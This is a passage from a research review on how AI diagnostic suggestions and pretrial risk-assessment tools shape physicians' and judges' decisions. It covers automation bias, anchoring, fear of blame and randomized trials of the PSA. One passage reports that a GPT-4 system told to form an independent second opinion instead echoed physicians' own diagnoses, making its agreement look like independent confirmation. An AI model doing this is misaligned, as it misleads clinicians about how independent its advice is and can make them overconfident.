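Another analysis included only patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, and the advantage disappeared. The sentence reporting the results is garbled, but the accuracies appear to be 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with one diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning.

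These percentages fit a set of eight patients, and they are so high that the model was probably right about all eight. The list therefore seems to work as well as reasoning when the advice is good, but the check can't show how the formats compare when the advice is bad. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that the check leaves out the patients for whom AI made the most difference.

A cleaner experiment would build all three displays from one ranked list per patient, so that the first diagnosis was always the same.

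Dropout and the age of the model also limit the result. Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 didn't finish, leaving groups of 23 to 30 people. If one format made people more likely to quit, the groups were no longer fully comparable. The experiment ran in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may work better with more accurate models.

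### Better lists without much better first choices

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave physicians much harder cases. They used 302 published case reports, most of which had been difficult even for experts to diagnose, and AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnosis.

Twenty internists worked in pairs. Both members of a pair read the same case and wrote down three to ten possible diagnoses. Both then revised their lists. One could use internet searches and medical references, and the other could also use AMIE. The suggested opening question to AMIE was what the ten most likely diagnoses were and why.

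| | Right diagnosis in first place | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE clearly improved the physicians' lists of diagnoses. In 73 cases, physicians using it added a correct diagnosis they had missed, and in 11 they dropped a correct one they already had. With search, the figures were 37 and 12. AMIE's ratio of gains to losses was far better than that in Friedman's trial of older programs, where physicians gained about twice as many correct diagnoses as they lost.

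But AMIE hardly improved physicians' first choices compared with search. When the right diagnosis was on their list, they put it first about 49% of the time with AMIE and about 55% with search. The extra diagnoses were often correct, but physicians didn't recognize them as the most likely.

McDuff and colleagues report that the physicians tended to anchor on their own first lists, and that asking for those lists before offering help may have made this worse. The average list grew from 6.4 diagnoses to 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE, so a small part of the improvement may come from the longer lists.

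The copilot trial had a similar result. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in about half of them an AI displayed a list of possible diagnoses that it updated during the conversation. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. They included the right one 75% of the time with the AI and 62% without it, a statistically significant difference. They ranked it first 57% of the time with the AI and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

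The benefit seemed largest for difficult cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points for the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 for the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because a case counted as hard if the unaided physicians in the same experiment did badly on it. Any case on which those physicians were merely unlucky would count as hard and make the AI look helpful.

The table sets the agreement rates for wrong suggestions, given earlier, beside those for right ones.

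| | Physician matched the AI: suggestions hidden | Physician matched the AI: suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| AI's leading suggestion was right | 64% | 82% |
| AI's leading suggestion was wrong | 40% | 57% |

Seeing the suggestions raised physicians' agreement with them by similar amounts, about 18 points when the suggestions were right and 16 points when they were wrong. The physicians still benefited overall, because the leading suggestion was right in about 62% of the consultations. Both increases are imprecise because the sample was small.

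### Advice that leaves out or misses the right diagnosis

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians, from recent trainees to senior hematologists, to each diagnose five real patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians answered first from the admission record, again after seeing ten likely diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

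The list improved the physicians' scores, and the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. The less experienced physicians and those from other specialties benefited most. Hematologists, who had done well from the start, did not improve significantly.

When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high (uncertainty range 6 to nearly 5,900). Showing the reasoning did not help. Yu and colleagues conclude that such lists often mislead physicians.

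The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the measure grouped answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse. A list without the right diagnosis can seldom improve an answer, so a large difference was almost certain even if no physician was misled. Physicians also rated the faulty lists as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone had spotted the fault.

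The reasoning's failure to help here doesn't necessarily contradict the radiology experiment, where radiologists saw the reasoning before they answered and it led to one diagnosis. Yu's physicians had already answered twice when they saw the reasoning, which supported a list they had already seen. It might have helped more if they had seen it earlier.

Physicians might also get a different list if they asked again. Yu and colleagues ran each of seven models five times on 158 patient records and compared the results. GPT-4o's lists were the least stable, with a similarity of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. A trial that shows every physician the same saved list can't measure this variation.

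Single recommendations can also mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

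These falls are much larger than one would expect from Spitzer's single-diagnosis group, where at most 31% of radiologists repeated a wrong answer. The run of ten good suggestions may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed. A radiologist who is unsure of a mammogram rating can easily accept a neighboring category on the scale, whereas a wrong diagnosis in words may conflict with something visible on the scan. Spitzer's experiment therefore does not prove that a single diagnosis protects physicians from error.

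*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice.

### A chat window or a required step

In the trials described so far, the advice appeared on the screen or the researchers supplied a question that would produce it. A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues let physicians decide how to use a language model. Half of the 50 participants could consult the model as well as their usual resources while they worked through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who used only conventional resources.

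Access to good advice was evidently not enough, perhaps because physicians didn't know how to question the model or didn't ask it for a complete answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that they had set up to avoid these problems. They used the same cases as the 2024 trial and the same scoring, which gave points for the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

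All 70 physicians had to paste the case into the system, which returned five ranked diagnoses and seven possible next steps. One group did this at the start. The other group answered first, pasted in their answers along with the case, and received a comparison that pointed out agreements and disagreements and criticized both sides.

Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians went first, compared with 75% without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on just the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither group beat the AI by itself, which scored 87%. The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians with a language model don't always outperform the model alone.

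The physician-first group's improvement from 75% to 82% includes whatever the physicians would have gained from a second look, because the 75% baseline consists of their own first answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinions were often not independent, even though they had instructed the system to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them. When it hadn't seen any answers, its list included all three diagnoses of a physician who had worked on the same case only 3% of the time.

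A list is less useful as a source of new ideas when the AI repeats the physician's own diagnoses, because that leaves less room for ones she has missed, such as a torn aorta. The repetition may also make her overconfident, since it looks like agreement from a second adviser. A designer could avoid the problem by having the model write its list before it receives the physician's answers.

Physicians can change their minds when a model disagrees with them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble and asked four multiple-choice questions. Physicians received a prepared GPT-4 answer for two of the questions and could question the model freely for the other two. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man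 play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

Much of this gain came from one question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department, and 62% chose a stress test within a few days. The prepared GPT-4 answer recommended the emergency department. But when Goh and colleagues repeated the question with the version of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the physicians' most common mistake. Results from a single patient can therefore depend heavily on which answer the model gives.

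### Why some gains are so much larger

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain of these trials. In it, 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 written cases of different rare diseases, then diagnosed them again the same day after seeing advice from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The advice named one main diagnosis and five alternatives, combining a single recommendation with a menu.

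Attending physicians improved from 42% to 69%, and more senior physicians from 59% to 83%. Of the 1,680 pairs of answers, 435 changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong.

The absence of any harm is limited reassurance, because the advice had few chances to cause it. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 40 cases. Even then, the error could make a physician give up a right answer only if the physician had already found it alone, which was probably uncommon in cases that the model also got wrong.

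The study has clearer evidence of underreliance. Physicians were wrong both before and after the advice 437 times. The four cases where the main diagnosis shown was wrong account for at most 168 of these, so physicians stayed wrong at least 269 times when the main diagnosis shown was right.

To compare the trials, the table gives the physicians' gain divided by the AI's lead over unaided physicians for each trial that reports both. These ratios are rough because the trials used different scores.

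| Trial | AI's lead, in points | Physicians' gain, in points | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| McDuff and colleagues, first diagnosis | 13 | 9 | 70% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 12 | 7 | 57% |
| 2024 trial with optional chat | 16 | 2 | 13% |

The orthopedic result no longer looks unusual. Li's physicians gained more points mainly because the model had far more information about these diseases than they did. The exception is the 2024 trial, where nothing ensured that physicians would see the model's full answer. Experience with generative AI may also have mattered, since about 32% of the participants in that trial had never used it, compared with 8% in Everett's trial.

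The measured gain also depends heavily on the comparison group. Li's physicians and Everett's physician-first group served as their own baseline. In McDuff's trial, physicians who revised their answers with search and no AI raised their share of correct first diagnoses by 8.4 points, nearly as much as those with AMIE. Without that group, the whole gain with AMIE would have seemed to come from the AI. Li's physicians couldn't look anything up between rounds, so a second look could explain some of their 26-point gain, but probably not all of it.

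Scoring probably explains why some lists look more useful than others. In both McDuff's trial and the copilot trial, lists helped more when physicians could submit several diagnoses and get credit for any of them. Spitzer's radiologists had to choose one diagnosis, and their list group gained little. A hospital that wants physicians to order the right tests may care about the whole list, because a condition in third place can still prompt a scan. The first diagnosis matters more when physicians must make a decision at once, such as whether to give a clot-dissolving drug.

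### Physicians' notes in a working hospital

Most of these physicians knew that researchers were studying their diagnoses, and none were seeing real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Before the appointment, a chatbot interviewed some of the patients and wrote the specialist a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

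Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each chatbot report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with a report and 4.4 minutes without one. Such short visits leave little time to check a suggestion, so specialists might copy it.

To check whether specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's content, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two groups' notes apart. It did little better than chance, and they found no significant differences in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatments. They take these results as strong evidence that the specialists had not done so.

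The result makes wholesale copying unlikely. But a classifier detects consistent patterns across many notes, and it could easily miss a wrong suggestion that changed the diagnosis of a few patients. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of the cases that Tao and colleagues compared. Most of the other notes were blank, and outright disagreement was rare. Without a baseline from unaided specialists or separate figures for right and wrong suggestions, this rate doesn't show how much the reports influenced specialists or whether the specialists caught the chatbot's mistakes.

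## Risk scores and recommended actions in bail and sentencing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return to court or require a payment, known as money bail or cash bail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

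A judge who sets bail has to predict what the defendant will do and decide how much risk is acceptable. Many courts use a decision aid that helps with both by providing a risk score, which is a prediction, and a recommended action. Courts usually introduce the two together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes judges' decisions.

### How a criminal record becomes a score

Some of these tools are simple enough to score by hand. McKay lists the point values that Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013.

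| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Missed a court date in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanor convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a serious felony (class A, B or C) | 1 |
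| Missed a court date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 counts as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the category but not the points.

Suppose the police arrest a man who has another case pending (7 points), misdemeanor convictions (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified address (2). His total is 13, so the judge hears "moderate risk". If he also can't show a means of support, his total is 14 and the judge hears "high risk".

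Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), it combines eight facts about criminal history with the defendant's age. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

### How a score becomes a recommendation

A score ranks defendants by risk, but someone still has to choose a cutoff, and that choice depends on how bad they think each kind of mistake is.

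Suppose officials think a missed court date or new arrest is five times as bad as jailing someone before trial. If jail would reliably prevent the misconduct, they should recommend release whenever the risk is below 20%. If they think the misconduct is only twice as bad, the cutoff is 50%. The same predicted risk of 30% would therefore lead to a recommendation of jail under the first cutoff and release under the second.

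The PSA separates scoring from recommending. Scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning them into a recommendation, based on local circumstances and values. Two counties can therefore recommend different actions for defendants with identical scores.

In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for every low-risk and moderate-risk defendant. According to Albright (2025), *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, about 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature recommended release for scores below 14, while a cutoff that matched the judges' earlier behavior would have recommended it only for scores below 4.

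### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Before the law changed, Kentucky judges could already hear the defendant's risk category. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of the arrest and described the defendant and the alleged crime, and the judge decided within a few minutes. After the change, the officer also passed on the recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, which the judge could overrule with a short reason such as "flight risk". The officer gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method stayed the same.

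Albright used about 131,000 cases to estimate the recommendation's effect. The main analysis takes the change over time in release without money bail among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and subtracts the change among high-risk defendants. This method, called differences-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all cases equally, such as a general shift in judges' attitudes.

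Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. It rose for defendants at every score below the cutoff, from a 14.8-point increase among those with a score of 0, whose starting rate was 60%, to a 10.1-point increase among those with a score of 13, whose starting rate was 18%.

This method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law. They changed in the same way before it, but the data cover less than three months of that period. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offenses, so Albright left those offenses out.

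A second analysis covers only defendants near the cutoff, because a defendant with 13 points is very similar to one with 14. After the law, release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because the risk category also changes from moderate to high at 14 points, and more of the defendants above the cutoff had felony convictions.

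Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% release rate just above the cutoff. This method, called differences-in-discontinuities, compares the jump at the cutoff before and after the law.

### Separating the recommendation from the category

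The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had been optional before. This complicates both analyses, because some of the increase could come from judges who were hearing the category for the first time.

Albright estimated how often judges already used the risk category before the law by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the category changes but the recommendation doesn't. Defendants just below this cutoff were 7.9 percentage points more likely than those just above it to be released without money bail before the law, and 9.9 points more likely after it. If the category influences all judges equally once they hear it, judges were using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

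The estimate at the higher cutoff therefore includes the recommendation plus a fifth of the effect of changing the category from high to moderate:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of the category

Albright calculates that the category's effect was between 0 and 8.1 points. This puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a relative increase of 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff. The 50% figure from the main analysis is an upper limit.

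The 30–40% range is less precise than it looks because it is calculated as if the 80% were exact, although the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points could easily be due to chance.

Albright avoids this problem in another check, which looks at people arrested for misdemeanors who had a score of 0. A judge who hears about such a case already knows that the defendant is low risk, so hearing the category adds almost nothing. The rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is probably the clearest evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without giving the judge any new information about risk.

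The category label also affected decisions at the lower cutoff. The recommendation was the same on both sides, but judges treated "low risk" defendants more leniently than nearly identical "moderate risk" ones. A designer who leaves out the recommendation can still influence decisions by choosing where to set the cutoffs.

### Blame as a reason to follow a recommendation

If the recommendation told judges nothing new, they must have had another reason to follow it. Albright suggests that it protected them from blame.

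People can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime. They can't see the opposite mistake, because nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved. In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs:

cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for the misconduct

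Suppose money bail leaves half of defendants in jail and the judge loses 2 units for each person jailed, so her expected loss from money bail is 1 unit. If she loses 5 units from blame when a released defendant commits misconduct, she should release anyone whose risk of misconduct is below 20%. If the legislature recommended release, she can point to that recommendation, and if doing so reduces her loss from blame to 3 units, she should release anyone with a risk below 33%. She now releases more defendants, although her prediction for each one is unchanged.

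Some judges have openly shifted responsibility for their release decisions. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Going against a recommendation can also add to the blame when a decision turns out badly. A man killed someone after a Milwaukee court released him on low bail, and critics of the district attorney pointed out that the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

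These examples make the explanation plausible, but the Kentucky data can't confirm it. The data show that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction, but judges may also have thought the legislature's wishes deserved weight, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Surveys of judges before and after a similar change might help separate these motives.

Recommendations may have had an even larger effect on immigration detention. Albright cites David Hausman's finding that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release. But the agency changed its predictions at the same time, which may explain part of the drop.

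*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this more generally. It treats the recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it, so the recommendation can change what a person wants to do as well as what the person believes.

A simplified version takes the earlier example, in which the judge's cutoff is 20%, and adds a penalty of 0.5 units for departing from any recommendation. If the tool recommends money bail, her loss from releasing the defendant becomes 5 × risk + 0.5, so she releases only people with a risk below 10%. If it recommends release, her loss from requiring money bail becomes 1.5, so she releases anyone with a risk below 30%. For a defendant she considers a 15% or 25% risk, the recommendation can change her decision without changing her estimate of the risk.

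Following a recommendation out of fear of blame is different from automation bias, because the judge may check everything, conclude that the recommendation is wrong, and follow it anyway. More training in spotting errors wouldn't help her much. Withholding the recommendation might help in cases where she is likely to have important information that the tool lacks.

### Doctors who overrule an AI

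Malpractice research provides some evidence on blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed a chest abnormality. One of five groups read nothing about AI, and the other four read different accounts of an AI's involvement.

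Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed a problem if the AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that when the AI and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

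A radiologist can reduce this risk by ordering another scan whenever the AI flags something. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, worries that this would raise costs and frighten patients unnecessarily. An experimenter who looked only at the radiologist's decisions might mistake this caution for trust in the AI.

How a radiologist works with the AI may also matter. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a hypothetical malpractice case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. The radiologist missed the bleeding in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the radiologist's effort to check.

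The radiologist was wrong in these cases, so they show that overruling a correct AI can make a mistake look worse, but not that following an incorrect AI protects a doctor. Bettelheim also cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI or the hospitals that adopted it. In November 2026, the American Medical Association asked for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. Kentucky judges could point to a law that recommended their decision, but doctors who follow an AI may have nothing comparable.

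### The first randomized trial of the PSA

The Kentucky study relies on a change in the law, whereas researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first for a tool of this kind in real courts. When a case number ended in an even digit, the clerk's staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the defendant's history and a recommendation. In the other cases, the judge decided without the printout.

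The early data covered 1,891 defendants. Judges released 705 of 943 without cash bail when they did not have the PSA printout and 705 of 948 when they did, so at first glance the PSA had no effect.

Showing judges the PSA printout had a small effect on which defendants they released. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including the recommendations that judges never saw. Judges agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

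Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the decisions became more accurate. They counted it as a mistake to release someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or to require cash bail from someone who would have done neither if released without it. However, nobody can observe the second mistake directly.

Randomization gets around this. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, including the same unknown number who would cause no trouble if released. If judges without the PSA release 600 such defendants and judges with it release 620, the PSA must have prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions. The researchers don't need to know the total number of such defendants.

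By this measure, the PSA did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, and following it in every case would probably have made them worse. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges working alone required it for 25%, and the extra bail was often unnecessary. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when deciding from the same facts.

This ranking depends partly on values. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of missed court dates, the judges clearly did better than the PSA only if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. With a lower weight, the comparison was inconclusive.

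*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the trial. The court officials who set bail moved modestly toward the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a score of 5 for the risk of a new arrest, they released 45% without cash bail when they had the PSA and 58% when they didn't. The share of defendants involved in new criminal activity didn't change significantly (28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other group), and neither did missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

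Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA didn't distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk defendants in Dane County. Bail also seemed to make little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without payment but not if they had to pay a small amount of cash bail. If that estimate is right, even perfect predictions could hardly have improved the results.

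### Why a risk score may not identify who needs bail

A risk score normally predicts what a defendant will do if the judge releases them without bail, not how bail would change that behavior. Imai, Shin and colleagues divide defendants into four groups to show why this distinction matters.

| Group | New arrest if released without bail? | New arrest if the judge requires bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
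| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

Defendants can still commit crimes after a judge requires bail, because some pay it and others get out later. An ordinary risk score treats the "preventable" and "hopeless" groups alike because they have the same risk without bail, but bail prevents a crime only in the preventable group. In the "backlash" group, bail causes a crime, perhaps because the defendant lost a job after a few days in jail.

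Imai and colleagues propose that tools should estimate which group a defendant is likely to belong to, and combine that estimate with explicit values for the harm of crime and the harm of bail. They haven't built such a tool, but they used the idea to evaluate a second PSA trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing.

Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA recommendations, while Dane County judges were more lenient. The table gives shares of all cases in each group.

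| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA recommended release, judge required cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |

Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended release, judges released about 20% without seeing the recommendation and 28% when they saw it. This relative increase of about 40% is similar to the one in Kentucky, although these judges saw the scores and the recommendation together.

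Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on one's values. It made judges more lenient, so it looks better to someone who considers cash bail very harmful. Imai and colleagues found that the PSA helped under a wider range of assumptions when they treated cash bail as more harmful. For many other combinations of values, the data didn't clearly show whether the PSA helped or hurt.

### When judges overrule the tool

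Judges can be right to overrule a recommendation if they have information that the tool lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested how often this is true in a large mid-Atlantic city.

The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate skill at predicting misconduct from a preference for leniency. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the study estimated what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, it used the outcomes of similar defendants whose cases had gone, more or less at random, to more lenient judges.

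About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, their decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked the exceptions at random. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The more accurate and less accurate judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances when deciding on bail, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after someone else in their court was arrested for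 a serious violent crime while on release, although that arrest provided almost no information about the next defendant.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where following the PSA in every case would probably have been worse than leaving decisions to the judges. This may be partly because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so it couldn't do worse than the judge by releasing too few people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had written them, including the cutoff. A tool can predict well and still give poor recommendations if its cutoff is too strict. The tools and places also differed, and the PSA's predictions in Dane County were weak.

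The results also make it hard to recommend one rule for all judges. Forcing everyone to follow the algorithm would improve most judges' decisions but discard what the best ones know. A court could give more discretion to judges with good records, but it would need many cases per judge to identify them reliably.

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that judges differ greatly in how often they follow a tool's recommendations. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70%. Judges who often disagreed with the tool gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and the area they served also predicted how often they followed the tool, but half of the variation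 remained unexplained.

Judges who usually followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, but the defendants assigned to the two groups had similar recidivism rates. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without reducing public safety. This fits the Dane County estimate that bail changes the behavior of very few defendants.

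An average acceptance rate does not show these differences. The average is 55% in a court where every judge follows 55% of recommendations, and also in one where half the judges follow 30% and half follow 80%. In the second court, but not the first, a defendant's freedom depends heavily on which judge gets the case.

### Aims other than predicted risk

All these studies evaluate decisions mainly by missed court dates and new crimes, but a judge may have other aims. For example, a judge might release a single parent despite a somewhat higher risk because jail would leave the children without care. If the parent then misses a court date, the decision counts as an error, although the judge may have accepted that risk deliberately.

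Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in their city lets judges consider a defendant's characteristics only if they are relevant to the risk of misconduct. The researchers also got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, when they weighted misconduct by its cost to society, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels.

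This is a good reply for that city, but it doesn't rule out every other aim. The children in the example wouldn't appear in any of these checks. Judges may consider such things even when the law forbids it. The law can also be broader elsewhere, as in Dane County, where judges must also consider a defendant's ties to the community.

Albright cites ethnographic studies by Angèle Christin and Dasha Pruss that found people in courts used algorithms differently from how officials expected. Pruss studied judges who resisted a tool for predicting new crimes. Low agreement can therefore mean that a judge considered the recommendation and rejected it, or paid no attention to it. Court records often don't show which happened, because they leave out what the judge read or discussed.

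### Recommended sentences

At sentencing, a judge has to punish the crime as well as consider future risk, and these aims can conflict. A young defendant may be more likely to commit another crime but also seem less to blame, so a higher risk score doesn't always justify a longer sentence.

Many courts use sentencing guidelines, which recommend a punishment based on the crime and the defendant's record. The closest thing to an experiment on these recommendations is a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) of cases in which the recommendation was miscalculated. Albright reports that errors in either direction affected the sentences judges gave, even after accounting for other features of the case.

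The study provides unusually direct evidence of overreliance, though it didn't involve AI. The recommendations were wrong by the guidelines' own rules, so judges had no good reason to follow them. Anchoring could explain the result. Fear of blame could too, because a sentence that matches the recommendation is easy to defend.

Decision-makers may also respond differently to the same kind of advice depending on a defendant's age or social and economic position. Albright cites evidence of this from Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, who gave judges hypothetical sentencing cases, and from Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who studied risk scores at sentencing in Virginia. A tool that ignores income can still lead to unequal sentences if judges take a high score more seriously when the defendant is poor.

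### No test of a menu of actions

None of the court studies described here gave judges a menu of recommended actions. They compared a recommendation with no recommendation, a tool with no tool, or judges' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, so they can't show whether a judge would decide better with one recommended action or with several.

Judges in Utah could release a defendant, set low bail, set high bail or order detention. The tool could present a menu by marking two of these options as reasonable and listing the likely outcomes of each. A trial could then randomly assign cases to this menu, a single recommendation or the risk score alone.

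The research on blame suggests that a menu may influence judges less than a single recommendation does, because a judge who fears criticism can safely choose any action on an official menu. This would help judges who know something important about the defendant. But if the legislature had given Kentucky judges a menu that included both release and money bail, many might have kept requiring money.

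## Explanations attached to a recommendation

A designer who offers a single recommendation can attach the reasons for it, hoping that people will notice when the reasons are bad. A physician who sees reasons beside a diagnosis of heart attack could use them to check the diagnosis, but she could also find it more convincing simply because it comes with reasons.

### Checking and persuasion

These two effects look different in the data. Suppose people who see a recommendation without an explanation accept 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice.

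If an explanation lets half the people who receive it check the advice reliably, that half will accept all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, while the others behave as before. If the explanation is only persuasive, some of the people who would have rejected the advice will accept it, whether or not it is right. In the table, the assumed share is a quarter of those who would have rejected it.

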